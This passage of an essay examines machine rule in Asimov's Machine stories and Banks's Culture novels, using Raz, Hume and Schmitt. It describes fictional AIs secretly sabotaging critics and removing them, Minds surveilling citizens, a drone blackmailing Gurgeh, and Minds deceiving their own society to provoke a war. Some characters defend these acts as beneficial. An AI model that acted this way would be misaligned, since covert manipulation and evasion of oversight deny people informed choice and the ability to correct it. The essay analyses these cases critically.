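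The people who are harmed are harder to persuade. Villafranca might have agreed to a general rule that moved dangerous executives to other jobs, perhaps with compensation. He is much less likely to have agreed to receive bad figures, see his canal cave in and take the blame.

### Authority without orders

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended authority without relying on consent. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's, and what standing a demand to do so has. He answers that authority is a service to the people under it. It is legitimate if following its directives helps them do what they already have good reason to do, better than relying on their own judgement would. The matter must also be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

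The Machines' ordinary advice does well on this test. A steel manager already has reason not to make steel that nobody will buy. The Machine can predict world demand and he can't, so he will usually do better by following its figure than by working out his own. The test doesn't require him to have voted for the Machine or to understand it.

The hidden corrections are different. No Machine told Vrasayana to give up his plant, so we can't ask whether following a directive would have served his reasons. The people who built the rival plant did receive good advice, and on Raz's view the Machine may have had authority over them, but that doesn't give it authority over Vrasayana. If Villafranca was telling the truth, he did get directives, but following them helped cause a cave-in, which he had every reason to avoid. And when a Machine recommends 80,000 tons to an executive because it predicts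 he will make 100,000, the directive isn't meant to be followed.

On Raz's account, a ruler who issues no directives seems unable to claim a right to rule, even if it serves its subjects' reasons. Villafranca also had reason to want peace, and the Machines served that reason by getting him out of the way. Similarly, a railing on a cliff path keeps walkers safe without any instruction, but it has no authority over them. The town may be justified in putting it up because it saves lives, and the Machines may be justified in the same way if Calvin is right about the danger. That justification defends what the Machines achieve but doesn't show that they have a right to rule.

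Raz also thinks people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani (2021) describes this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* as the ability to form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy. She argues that this is often difficult, partly because people may be unable to compare the value of acting on better reasons with the value of deciding for themselves. If she is right, many authorities that act openly also have trouble meeting the condition. The Machines at least have an excellent record of preventing war and famine, which people can judge without understanding how the Machines work.

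But that record is misleading, because the corrections look like errors. Clarke reads the errors as a trick to make people believe the Machines are fallible and humans still have a role. Calvin gives a different motive, but the errors could still have this effect. People who see them will think the Machines are slightly less competent and much less powerful than they are.

### Removing the objectors

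When Calvin explains her theory, Byerley says "How horrible!" and she answers "Perhaps how wonderful!" Asimov Reviews, a fan site that considers the story weak, understates his reaction by calling him "vaguely disturbed". Reger sees in Calvin's answer the beginnings of Asimov's own belief in central government, even against people's wishes. He quotes a 1987 editorial in which Asimov wrote that someone was going to govern him, and that he preferred a distant bureaucrat to the neighbourhood bully. That preference is reasonable, but it concerns a bureaucrat whom citizens know about and can write to.

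Calvin is biased in favor of robots. In the previous story, "Evidence", she says that she likes robots considerably better than people and that a robot would make the best possible ruler. She says it would be incapable of tyranny or corruption, and would never let people find out that a robot had ruled them, because knowing would hurt them. She thinks Byerley is such a robot.

Byerley also protests that, if she is right, the Society for Humanity is right too, and people have lost their say in their future. Calvin replies that they never had a say, because the weather, war and economic forces always decided their future for them. But unlike a drought, the Machines single out their critics, and on Calvin's theory they do so even though the critics' main complaint is true. When Villafranca blamed the Machine for the cave-in, the head of his Region dismissed the accusation as what a member of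 the Society would naturally say.

The Society's members are powerful people who run factories and farming combines. They resent being "the Machine's office-boy", and Byerley suspects them of wanting power for themselves. A government would be entitled to remove executives who were sabotaging the world's food or steel. But Byerley's evidence of sabotage was the failures, and if the Machines caused them, he has shown only that these people hold influential jobs and disapprove of the Machines.

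Removing opponents from their posts also makes the system harder to correct. Clarke argues that people need some way to change the values built into machines, because a future society may not share them. In Asimov's world, the people most likely to demand a change are the ones who are removed. Calvin predicts that Byerley will keep running into trouble if he tries to ban the Society, even though he heads the world government and wants to protect the Machines.

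## The Culture at home: citizens watched and governed by machines

In the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, published from 1987 to 2012, everyone knows that machines run their world, whereas Byerley has to guess it from late canals and idle mines. The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people and intelligent machines. Most of them live on Orbitals, artificial rings some three million kilometres across that circle a star. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the starships and many of the Orbitals. Drones, smaller robots about as clever as a human, are citizens like everyone else.

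Machine rule should be easy to defend in the Culture, because its rulers, the Minds, are mostly kind, nobody is poor and anyone may leave. If citizens still have a complaint, it is probably about what the Minds don't tell them.

### Manners and slap-drones

*A few notes on The Culture*, an essay Banks posted online in 1994, describes a society without laws. People follow agreed manners instead, and anyone who ignores them may stop getting invitations or find sarcastic anonymous articles about himself on the information network. People have little reason to steal, because they can have almost any object they ask for. Those who long to rule others mostly end up playing elaborate games in virtual reality.

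The Culture offers a murderer treatment and assigns him a slap-drone, which follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. People who are violent but have not killed get milder versions. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Gurgeh, a champion game-player, explains the system to a foreigner. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* quotes Gurgeh's remark that people with slap-drones "don't get invited to too many parties" (Jacobs, 2009).

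Banks also writes, while discussing funerals, that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory". The slap-drone is an exception, because a murderer can refuse the treatment but not the drone. This is open coercion, since he and his neighbours know what the drone is for and who sent it.

The philosopher Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, finds the idea a plausible extension of electronic ankle tags. He argues that a society with such drones no longer needs a criminal justice system, so the state loses one of its central functions. That conclusion seems hasty, because someone still has to decide whether a person committed a murder before a drone is assigned to prevent another. Gurgeh says it is hard to get away with anything because everybody carries a terminal, a device that connects them to the local Mind. The evidence would presumably come from the Mind's records, and Banks mentions no trial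 or appeal. People in the Culture usually live for 350 to 400 years, so a man who kills at thirty may have the drone for more than three hundred years, however much he changes.

Banks describes more of a procedure for protecting children. If a parent mistreats a child, people close to the child may supervise its upbringing, usually with a Mind's help, but a small-scale democratic process has to approve this. He could have imagined a similar process for murderers.

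In *Surface Detail* (2010), Lededje Y'breq, a slave murdered by her owner, wakes in a new body aboard a Culture ship. The ship will help her get home but wants a slap-drone to go with her, because it suspects she means to kill her owner. Like the man with the cancelled ticket, she faces restraint for something she hasn't done. But the ship tells her about the drone, so she can argue, and she gets away from it by finding another ship to take her.

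### What the Minds can know

Jacobs points out that a Mind monitors all its inhabitants to make sure they are content. They can tell it to stop listening to their conversations, and it seems to obey, at least for a time. But they can't confirm that it has stopped, because they would notice no difference if it were still listening.

The Minds can examine a living brain closely enough to know what it will do next, but they treat this as taboo, according to the science-fiction magazine Reactor. *Look to Windward* (2000) suggests that if the Culture ever wrote down its laws, the privacy of thought would come first. The fan site TV Tropes compares the Minds' disgust at manipulating brains to the human taboo on bestiality.

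In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the *Grey Area* breaks the taboo. It searches an old officer's memory for evidence of a genocide, then gives him dreams in which he suffers as his victims did, and he dies. The ship's aim is arguably benign, since it wants to expose a crime that the man's country has covered up. Other Minds still shun it and call it an obscene nickname.

The novels give some reason to believe that the taboo against mind-reading works. In *Look to Windward*, a visitor comes to an Orbital as part of a plot to kill billions of its inhabitants. His superiors have hidden the plan even from his own memory in case someone reads his mind, but the Orbital's Mind doesn't. Keeping the rule puts those lives at risk, and a ruler that cared only about results would probably have broken it.

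The *Grey Area* is weaker evidence, because it hardly conceals what it does. A Mind that read people secretly and used what it learned tactfully would not acquire a nickname, as the *Grey Area* has. The people it read couldn't detect this, so they would depend on another Mind to notice and object. Even then, the penalty might be light. According to Banks, AIs with serious personality problems can choose between redesign, a more limited role and a restricted exile. The *Grey Area* keeps its ship and its freedom, and other Minds give it a job in a crisis.

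### Blackmailing a citizen

The clearest example of covert coercion inside the Culture is the blackmail of Gurgeh at the start of his story. A drone called Mawhrin-Skel, apparently a bitter reject from Special Circumstances, the Culture's covert-action service, offers to help him cheat in a match against a talented girl. He accepts. The drone records everything and threatens to publish the recording unless he helps it get its old job back. Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, wants Gurgeh for a mission that will take years, and he agrees to go, partly to satisfy the drone.

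On the last page, readers learn that Mawhrin-Skel has been with Gurgeh throughout the mission under another name and is the narrator. Special Circumstances seems to have used the blackmail to recruit him, and as far as the book says, he never finds out. He knows that someone is coercing him, so this counts as coercion even on Nozick's narrow account, but he doesn't know who is behind it or why. If he complained, Special Circumstances could deny involvement and blame a drone it had already dismissed.

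Gurgeh can't lose his home or his income, so the drone threatens his reputation. Jacobs uses Gurgeh's cheating to argue that the Culture has not abolished scarcity, because only one player can win. He finds scarcity again in *Look to Windward*, where people who could have anything else are so desperate for concert seats that they reinvent money. Abundance protects citizens from many threats, but people who have everything else may fear disgrace more. In the Culture, machines hold most of the recordings.

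A Mind can also steer people without coercing them. In *Excession*, the ship *Sleeper Service* will help in an emergency only if Contact sends it a man named Genar-Hofoen, whom it wants to reconcile with a former lover. Contact offers him a generous reward and lies about the reason for the trip. He is free to refuse, and the ship may be right that the two need to talk, but he has to decide without knowing the trip's real purpose.

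### What voters can inspect

A defender of the Culture could say that such cases are rare and that its people have agreed to the system as a whole. They can vote on anything, and anyone who dislikes the result can leave. Nobody has to accept the system because they are poor. When the Culture decided to fight the Idirans, a religious empire, those who objected broke away and nobody stopped them.

According to Banks, anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time. Each citizen, human or machine, has one vote, and when a question concerns only one area, everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. A machine, such as the Hub that controls an Orbital, usually carries out the decision and monitors the result. Humans take turns as liaison officers but have little executive power. The more someone wants power, the more the Culture tries to keep it from them.

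Critics describe the Culture differently. Heath says that a "benevolent technocracy" of AIs makes all the important decisions, and Jacobs says that all power remains with the Minds. The political scientist Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, calls it a civilisation built on anarchist principles and managed mostly by machines. The academic article *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* calls its political structure "somewhat unclear". They disagree partly about what it means to decide. The citizens may choose a policy, but the Minds know what the options are and handle everything that follows.

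Some of the votes clearly matter. In *Look to Windward*, people on one Orbital quarrel for generations over a cable-car system that crosses wild country, and the electorate grows until the whole Orbital is voting. Whatever they decide, they can see whether the pylons are still standing.

A vote on surveillance would be different, because the Hub would both carry out the decision and report on whether it had done so. If the residents told it to stop recording conversations in private homes, they would see the same report whether or not it obeyed, so their vote wouldn't satisfy Lazar's publicity requirement.

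An independent inspector could check for them, but in the Culture only another Mind could reliably audit a Mind. *Excession* offers some evidence that Minds do check one another. A few of them secretly provoke a war with a sadistic species called the Affront, and other Minds uncover the plot. But ordinary citizens don't vote for that war, and they depend on machines to find out who started it.

The Minds' influence over opinion is harder to measure. Each Mind has only one vote, but people argue about ballots on a network that the Hub helps to run, and the Hub can talk to every resident at once. On a full Orbital of fifty billion people, a Hub that persuaded one voter in a hundred would move 500 million votes. It might do this openly and with good arguments, which would leave little to complain about. It could also get the same result by choosing which facts people came across.

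Voters on ships have less power, because some proposals would interfere with how the ship works. Banks says even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch an exploding star. He describes the status of the humans and drones aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". In an interview with the literary researcher Roberts (2014), he said that technology in the Culture is absolutely at people's command, but he was talking about machines that don't think. Passengers can only make requests of the ship's Mind.

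Banks imagines other ways for people to make their wishes known. Changing sex is easy in the Culture, so if women were treated worse than men, more people would become men until the pressure for equality grew. If most people spent their days drugged, everyone would know that something was wrong with ordinary life. These checks work even when people can't explain what is bothering them, but they don't help with a harm that nobody notices, such as a Mind secretly reading someone's thoughts.

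### Leaving the Culture

David Hume doubted that people consent to a government by staying in its country. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he said that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice to leave his country. We might as well claim, he wrote, that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority because he could jump into the sea.

Citizens of the Culture are much better off than Hume's passenger, since they can travel almost anywhere. They lose access to its technology if they renounce it for another civilisation, but their right to leave is still real. Compared with the life they would have had elsewhere, the Culture is only withdrawing a gift. But someone born there could reasonably compare leaving with the only life she has known, which includes advanced medicine, and she may feel that she is being asked to choose between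 her political principles and her health.

Contact also supervises people who leave the Culture. It makes sure they don't arrive in their new home with too great an advantage over the inhabitants, and it may intervene later if it sees fit. If someone takes a private starship to a backward planet to set himself up as a god, Contact may follow and stop him. This is easy to defend, because the people on that planet never agreed to his rule, and countries that let their citizens emigrate can still stop them from taking missiles.

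But watching emigrants does weaken the argument from consent. If staying shows that people accept the Minds' power, leaving ought to end that power, and for some emigrants it doesn't. Banks doesn't say whether Contact tells them how closely it will watch or for how long. A woman who left because she hated machine surveillance might live for decades in a village without computers and never know whether a machine was still watching her.

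Citizens who stay in the Culture can consent only to what they know about. Gurgeh could have left at any time before the blackmail, but staying doesn't show that he accepted a secret service that would trap him. The right to leave would protect citizens against hidden coercion only if they had some reason to suspect it.

The Peace faction is better evidence of consent. Just before the Idiran War, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral. Many of its members stayed out after the war because the rest of the Culture would not renounce force, and the faction still includes millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. Few real states have let so many people and so much equipment go at the start of a war. The split suggests that the majority, including its Minds, accepted an outcome that went seriously against its wishes.

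The people who left didn't have to emigrate either if their homes left with them, but a pacifist on a pro-war Orbital had to move, and so did a supporter of the war on a neutral one. Having a Mind on the same side probably helped too, since the ships could hardly have left without theirs. The split was over war, and nothing in Banks's account suggests that either side wanted to end government by machines. It is good evidence that people could refuse to fight for the Culture, but little evidence of whether a habitat could dismiss its Mind.

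### Reading the Culture as a dystopia

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, a blog essay from September 2025, argues that the Minds' control goes much deeper. The blogger deliberately reads the novels against their intended meaning and accepts characters' claims about the Culture only when events confirm them. On this reading, its citizens are pets in a "sugar bowl" they can't see. The Minds keep them harmless through propaganda or, more probably, genetic design, and have locked in the founding Minds' values.

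The evidence is that the citizens are suspiciously alike. Even Gurgeh, supposedly a misfit, shares nearly all the usual values. The Culture has no sociopaths and has to recruit outsiders when it needs one. Nobody has used its technology to raise an army of clones, so the blogger concludes that someone must prevent it.

The claim about sociopaths goes beyond the text and partly contradicts it. In his essay, Banks says that megalomaniacs exist in the Culture and that Contact employs a few apparently antisocial citizens. The point about clones is more interesting. Banks mentions only a convention that each person should give birth to one child. If even one in a billion of the Culture's thirty trillion citizens rebelled, there would be 30,000 rebels, yet oddly none of them causes trouble. A Mind quietly stopping them would explain this. It could also be that Banks never thought about it, but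 the blogger rules out explanations of that kind in advance.

The genetic claim has better support. Jacobs quotes a 1996 interview in which Banks said that people in the Culture are nice partly because of "altering their genetic inheritance to make themselves relatively sane and rational". In that account they changed themselves, while the blogger suspects the Minds did it. This matters because parents who openly debated such a change would be in a different position from people who never learned of it, although a child born thousands of years later would have had no part in that debate.

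The blogger cites the Culture's refusal to Sublime as an example of locked-in values. To Sublime is to leave the physical universe for a higher state, as other advanced civilisations have done. Banks told Roberts that the Culture stays because it wants to make the universe better and regards Subliming as selfish. That motive is also a fixed value, but it isn't evidence that the Minds impose it on anyone.

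Some readers thought the blogger had portrayed the Culture as too uniform. One mentioned the cable-car dispute and the Special Circumstances agents who become discouraged. Another doubted that the blogger's reading was so contrarian, since most of *Consider Phlebas*, the first novel, follows an enemy of the Culture. When a reader asked about a ship he couldn't trace, the blogger deleted the line and admitted that an AI system had invented the ship.

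Other readers accepted much of the description but not the verdict. They argued that breeding out sociopathy would be a benefit, and that any society needs some fixed values to survive. One said that if his life depended on a chess game against Garry Kasparov, he would let a computer choose the moves. That is sensible, but he would know the rules and what counted as winning, whereas a Mind also helps to shape what its citizens count as a good life.

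It does this partly through Marain, the language that Minds designed for the Culture. In *The Player of Games*, the drone travelling with Gurgeh notices that Gurgeh is thinking differently after months of speaking a foreign language. A reader offered this as an example of subtle control, and the blogger agreed. Jacobs had already called Marain a powerful training in "correct" ideology. Banks told Roberts that it encourages people to think clearly and even humanely, so it isn't really neutral.

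Still, in the same passage the drone suspects that Marain's powers are overrated. All children learn a language they didn't choose, and the Culture doesn't hide who designed this one. Jacobs goes too far when he says the Minds also oversee people's hormones. Citizens have glands that release mood-altering drugs, but Banks says these work at the owner's command.

Jacobs argues more persuasively that the Minds' wisdom might depend on their control. He notices that they often misjudge other civilisations, and suggests that they manage people well mainly when those people speak their language and use their drugs. If so, contentment at home is poor evidence of good judgement, because the Minds have helped to make their citizens easy to satisfy. The novels don't settle this, since Gurgeh and the quarrelling cable-car voters aren't especially easy to satisfy, and citizens who are bored or troubled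 by the Culture often join Contact.

The blogger reads agreement among citizens as a sign of control and disagreement as harmless entertainment that the Minds allow. This method is weak because nothing in the books could count against the dystopian reading. But a suspicious citizen would have the same difficulty, since she could treat every vote and every kindness as part of the Minds' management, and no evidence available to her would prove her wrong.

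Banks could simply decide that she was. When Roberts asked how far he endorsed the Culture's point of view, he answered "La Culture: c'est moi", and he told CNN that he would love to live there. Citizens of the Culture have no author to assure them that the Minds mean well, as readers do, and must rely on the Minds' own word.

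## Special Circumstances: the Culture's deniable violence abroad

The Culture's citizens at least know that Minds run their society, but people elsewhere in Banks's galaxy can live through a coup, an election or a war without learning that a Mind arranged it. When Contact wants to change another society and can't do it through ambassadors, Special Circumstances takes over with spies, mercenaries and killing machines.

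Banks stresses how badly Special Circumstances fits the rest of the Culture. The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, quote a passage from the first novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), in which he gives the service "an atmosphere of secrecy (in a society that virtually worshipped openness)". He calls its agents an elite in a society that abhors elites. He adds that no other part of the Culture better represents what it stands for, though none is less like its everyday life.

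In *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth?*, the sociologist Werner Binder describes Special Circumstances as a buffer zone that keeps everyone else's conscience clear. If an operation fails, citizens can say that this is the sort of thing Special Circumstances does. Plausible deniability, which protected American presidents from blame, here protects the self-respect of trillions of people.

In *Use of Weapons* (1990), the agent Diziet Sma defends the agents' work by saying they deal in "the moral equivalent of black holes", where the usual rules of right and wrong break down. When told that this sounds like a good excuse for bad behaviour, she replies that at least the Culture needs an excuse. She has a point, since people who feel they must justify a killing may kill less often, though that doesn't help the people they do kill.

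### The emperor's last game

In *The Player of Games*, Special Circumstances wants to bring down the Empire of Azad, a cruel state where a vast and complicated board game decides everyone's rank and the winner of the main tournament becomes emperor. Special Circumstances sends Gurgeh, the champion it recruited through blackmail, to compete as a foreign guest. Contact has kept the Empire secret from the Culture's citizens for decades, so although they can normally vote on anything, they have had no chance to vote on the operation.

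Gurgeh reaches the final and is about to beat the emperor, Nicosar. Nicosar's men disable the fire defences of the castle where the game is being held and let it burn, and Nicosar tries to shoot Gurgeh. Flere-Imsaho, the drone travelling with Gurgeh, deflects the shot, and it kills Nicosar. (Boucher and McAvan wrongly blame one of his marshals for the death.) The drone later refuses to say whether it aimed the deflected shot at him.

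The drone does admit that Gurgeh was a pawn. Before the final game, it had told Nicosar that Gurgeh was the Culture's champion and that the Culture would take over the Empire if he won. When Gurgeh asks whether the threat was real, the drone says it has no idea, because it didn't need to know.

Special Circumstances coerces Gurgeh by blackmail and the emperor, Nicosar, by a secret threat, and neither knows what it did to the other. The Empire soon collapses, and its subjects don't know that anyone staked their government on a game. Nobody has to answer for this, because Nicosar fires the gun himself, the drone can plead self-defence, and Contact can say that it only sent a skilled game player.

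A reader will find it hard to mind this very much. During the tournament the drone takes Gurgeh through the city's slums and shows him the secret broadcasts of torture that the ruling class watches for pleasure. He plays far more fiercely afterwards. What he saw was true, but the drone chose when to show it to him, and it wanted him to win. Banks also ends the story soon after the collapse, so we don't find out how many people died when the government fell or who replaced it.

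### A soldier who never sees the plan

*Use of Weapons* follows Cheradenine Zakalwe, a mercenary from outside the Culture who fights in other people's wars on its behalf. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Political History of the Future* (2018), an essay on the politics of science fiction, describes him supporting a tyrant in one place and starting a civil war in another, with only the hope that this serves some greater good. In the main story, Sma asks him to bring a retired politician, Beychae, back into public life to prevent a war. In return, Zakalwe asks for the address of a woman named Livueta.

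This is an offer, since he would be no worse off if he refused. But Special Circumstances knows how badly he wants to see her, and it doesn't tell him enough to judge what he is agreeing to. In one war he takes over a losing army and finds a way for it to win, and Sma then has to tell him that the Culture needs it to lose. His soldiers know even less than he does, and they are fighting for their country under a general whose employers have already decided it should lose.

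Sma also doesn't know her agent's true identity. Livueta reveals that the man calling himself Zakalwe is Elethiomel, who grew up with her family. During a civil war, he took Livueta's sister hostage, had her killed and sent their brother a chair made from her bones. The brother, the real Zakalwe, then killed himself. The CIA officials who wanted Lumumba dead looked for an agent without a conscience, but Special Circumstances benefits from using a man who is trying to atone for something unforgivable.

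Machines also do some of the killing in this novel. When bandits attack Sma, her drone Skaffen-Amtiskaw slaughters them with a knife missile (a small flying weapon) and plainly enjoys it. Sma is horrified, but the drone goes on working with her.

### A theft that somebody wanted

In *Excession*, a group of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang manages the Culture's response to an object that seems to be older than the universe. Some of these Minds also want to stop the Affront, a species that tortures its subject peoples and mistreats its own females and younger males. They manipulate the Affront into stealing a fleet of mothballed Culture warships, which gives the Culture an excuse for war.

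The Affront think they are exploiting a weakness in the Culture's defences, and most of the Culture thinks it is responding to an attack. The first victim we meet is Gestra Ishmethit, a shy man who lives alone at the warship store and has nothing to do with either side. The Affront kill him, but they are there because Minds from his own society wanted them to come. One of the ships that helped the Affront later destroys itself out of guilt.

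The conspirators' reasoning is worth considering, because every year the Culture waited, the Affront tortured more people, and citizens might never have supported a war without a provocation. But that reasoning also shows that the conspirators denied their fellow citizens an informed choice. Citizens had voted before fighting the Idirans, and those who disagreed could leave. A vote on the Affront would have been worth little, because voters would have believed the theft was unprovoked.

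The conspiracy also conflicts with two flattering views of the Minds. The international relations scholar Brown (2012), in *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata*, admires the Minds in this novel for their "decidedly un-human commitment to honesty", but several of them abandon it. Binder thinks the Culture has no material interest in the rest of the galaxy, because it already has everything it needs. But some of these Minds stopped being disinterested when something turned up that they didn't have, and Banks compared their behaviour to that of barbarian kings promised gold in the hills.

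The war ends almost as soon as it starts, when the object vanishes. In an epilogue we learn that it was an intelligent being assessing whether the local civilisations were ready for contact with something greater, and that it decided they weren't. Boucher and McAvan point out that the object is far more powerful than the Culture and has just judged it unready, yet it leaves instead of trying to improve it.

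### Chel and its dead

*Look to Windward* begins after a Special Circumstances operation has gone wrong. The Chelgrians lived under a rigid caste system, and Special Circumstances secretly arranged for them to elect a president from a low caste, expecting him to reform the system. Instead, a civil war broke out and billions of people died.

Rigging the election was more manipulation than coercion, since voters could still vote as they liked. The coercion came with the war, when armies conscripted, shelled and killed people who had never heard of Special Circumstances. This time the Culture admits what it did, which is to its credit, but the admission comes too late for the people who died. We don't hear of anyone who planned the operation even losing their job.

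Major Quilan, a Chelgrian soldier, lost his wife in the war and no longer wants to live. A senior priest has recruited him for a suicide mission to visit an Orbital and destroy the Mind that runs it. The Chelgrians believe their war dead can't enter heaven until someone avenges them. Quilan's superiors hide the plot even from his own memory, and the conspirators put the stored personality of a dead admiral in his head to guide him.

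The admiral is a spy for the Culture, so the Orbital's Mind knows about the attack all along. Its refusal to read Quilan's thoughts looks less noble because it had an informant inside his head. It stops the attack, then kills itself and Quilan, with his agreement. Both are tired of their memories. The Mind was a warship in the Idiran War, and it feels guilty about what it did then, not about Chel.

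Quilan's side had help from an advanced civilisation that it never identified. The Mind suspects these allies were Culture Minds who thought the Culture had grown complacent. If so, they were willing to let billions of their own citizens die to make the rest less complacent.

The Culture then sends an E-Dust assassin, a machine made of tiny particles that can take any shape, to kill the priest and his closest associates. It turns into a swarm of insects and eats the priest from the inside. Banks shows no trial or vote, and as far as we know, nobody looks very hard for the allies who supplied the weapons.

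Such a grotesque death is probably meant as a warning. Norman uses a line from the novel as an epigraph in *The Culture of 'The Culture'*: "Don't fuck with the Culture". A warning works only if the right people can guess who sent it, so this killing is deniable but not entirely secret. Other Chelgrian leaders will understand it, though a citizen on an Orbital may never hear about it.

### Jokes and grief

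The machines who do these things are likeable. Flere-Imsaho complains about its clumsy disguise and would rather be watching birds. Culture warships have names such as *Killing Time* and *Falling Outside the Normal Moral Constraints*. Brown finds the ships far more real and interesting than the human characters in *Excession*, and many readers would agree.

The drones' jokes make the violence easier to take, partly because they suggest a sense of proportion. But wit isn't evidence of good judgement, and in a real machine it might only be a style of speech. Skaffen-Amtiskaw is funny both before and after the massacre. If a government official refused to say whether they had killed an emperor on purpose, it would sound like a cover-up, but when Flere-Imsaho refuses, it reads as teasing.

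How Banks presents the victims matters more. Most of the people the Culture saves or harms in Azad appear as crowds, or as bodies on a screen. Quilan gets a large part of a novel, and we learn his memories of his wife before we learn what he has come to do. Phil Daoust, reviewing the book in The Guardian, called him a misguided but decent villain. His chapters make it difficult to still think of the Chelgrian war as a regrettable exception in a generally successful programme.

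### What the statistics could prove

Banks thought the programme was successful. In an interview that Norman quotes, he said the Culture "can prove statistically" that interfering is morally right, and according to Norman he defended Special Circumstances throughout his career. The statistical claim is an attractive answer to the charge of arrogance because it relies on the record of past interventions rather than the Minds' opinion of themselves.

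Banks was more doubtful in the fiction. Binder recalls that millions of citizens protested against the Idiran War by going into storage, asking to be woken when the Culture could statistically "prove" (the inverted commas are Banks's) that the war was justified. The proof takes hundreds of years, until the suffering the war supposedly prevented outweighs the suffering it caused. Balveda, an agent who fought in the war, is among those woken, and she ends her life a few months later.

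A good record may also fail to rule out a risk of rare disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful intervention saves 10 million lives and a failed one like Chel leads to 5 billion deaths. The policy then saves lives on average only if fewer than about two interventions in a thousand end in disaster. Suppose also that Special Circumstances has carried out 1,000 interventions without a disaster. If the true disaster rate were two in a thousand, the chance of that record would be 0.998^1000, or about 13.5 per cent. So a thousand successes in a row would not be enough to show that the policy does more good than harm.

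A service that had worked across a galaxy for thousands of years might have far more cases than that, and Minds are better at statistics than we are. But they would still need to know what would have happened if they had stayed away. For Azad, that means estimating how long the Empire would have lasted without Gurgeh, and Special Circumstances, which wanted the Empire gone, would be making the estimate.

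Even a sound average doesn't justify the Culture's intervention to Quilan, because nobody asked his wife whether she would take the risk. A widower who learns that his wife's operation succeeds 999 times in a thousand may accept that the doctor was right to recommend it, because his wife had consented.

### The temptations of a good cause

Brown compares the Culture's interference to humanitarian intervention and the "Responsibility to Protect", a doctrine that United Nations members endorsed in 2005. It holds that other countries may have to act when a government fails to protect its people from crimes such as genocide. The comparison fits the Culture's motives well, since Azad and the Affront treat their subjects appallingly, but it fits the Culture's method less well. Under the doctrine, any use of force goes to the Security Council, where governments have to argue for it in front of one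 another, while Special Circumstances consults nobody outside the Culture and hardly anyone inside it.

Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, another international relations scholar, argued in a 2013 obituary of Banks on the blog Duck of Minerva that the Culture faces the dilemma of a liberal empire. Such an empire wants other people to be free and is often tempted to use illiberal means to free them. The dilemma appears in all four novels, where somebody wants to end a tyranny or prevent a war and begins by deceiving the people who will have to live with the result.

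Jackson argues that the Culture failed in *Look to Windward* because it didn't take religion seriously enough. Religion helps explain the revenge, but less clearly the war, which began over caste. *Lawyers, Guns & Money* complains that Banks hardly examines how the Culture could have misjudged Chel so badly. That seems right, and the omission is frustrating because it leaves us unable to tell whether the Minds could avoid the next disaster by studying harder or whether such disasters are inherent in secret intervention.

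Norman rejects the view that the Culture is an empire. It takes no territory and exploits nobody, and he argues that it offers others the chance to become like itself "without actually forcing or actively coercing others to do so". The point about territory and exploitation is a fair reply to critics who compare the Culture with the British or Roman empires. The claim about coercion is hard to reconcile with the novels, in which the Culture threatens to conquer Azad, and Special Circumstances fixes the Chelgrians' election rather than offering them a fairer society.

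The Culture also benefits from these interventions. Banks wrote in *Consider Phlebas* that its citizens could satisfy every desire at home except "the urge not to feel useless". According to Norman, he told an interviewer that Contact's work lets people who already have everything feel good about themselves. People can do good partly to feel good, and the prisoners they free still benefit. But people who need to feel useful are poor judges of whether their help is needed.

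### If the Culture stayed at home

Defenders of Special Circumstances can answer that leaving people alone can also harm them. A prisoner whom the Empire of Azad tortures to entertain officials has nobody else to appeal to. If the Culture can easily save him and chooses not to, it can hardly say that his suffering is none of its business. *Lawyers, Guns & Money* admits that the Culture's kindness can be neurotic and self-flattering, but sides with the Culture for roughly this reason, because the Culture's main purpose is to reduce suffering.

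Secret intervention may also do less harm than open intervention. An open invasion of Azad would probably have killed many people and left the survivors under foreign occupation. A Chelgrian president known to have the Culture's backing might have lost all authority, because his opponents would have called him a puppet. Covert influence lets people feel that the reform is their own. Binder, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, adds that people who refuse all violence can often do so only because others are willing to fight for them.

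Before Chel, someone making this case could set the real victims of tyranny against the possible victims of a mistake. After Chel, the victims of a mistake are also real, and they number in the billions. This doesn't prove that the Culture should have left the caste system alone, but the need to do something is no longer enough to justify interfering, because the interference turned out to be worse than anything the Chelgrians had been doing to each other.

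Secrecy probably contributed to the disaster. Chelgrians were the people most likely to know how the castes would react to a low-caste president, but Special Circumstances couldn't ask them openly without giving the plan away. Some might have warned that the country would split, or suggested a slower reform.

The Culture also had choices that weaker reformers don't have because, as Brown points out, it is practically omnipotent compared with the societies it interferes with. The American officials who armed the Dominican dissidents could say that sending their own troops would have risked a wider war. The Culture could have announced that anyone who wanted to leave Azad or Chel was welcome, and sent ships that no local army could damage to collect them. That would be slow, and it would miss people whose rulers locked them up or who didn't want to abandon their homes. But it would not require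 lying, and if it went wrong, people could see it and say so.

### An emergency with no end

Boucher and McAvan interpret Special Circumstances through the work of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt argued in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, an emergency in which normal law no longer applies. On their reading, Special Circumstances makes that kind of decision for the Culture, which forbids itself violence and deceit but has set up an organisation to decide when the prohibition doesn't apply.

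The comparison with humanitarian intervention misses that Special Circumstances operates by exception, as its name suggests. No rule in the novels limits what it may do, and the conspirators in *Excession* decide for themselves that the Affront are a special case.

But Boucher and McAvan also say the exception arises from an existential threat, and most of these operations don't involve one. The Empire of Azad is no match for the Culture, and the Chelgrians were no danger to it until it had ruined their country. Binder notes that even the Idirans did not threaten it directly. Boucher and McAvan even claim that the service tries to push societies backwards technologically to keep them out of the galactic community, but in Azad and on Chel it is trying to change who governs.

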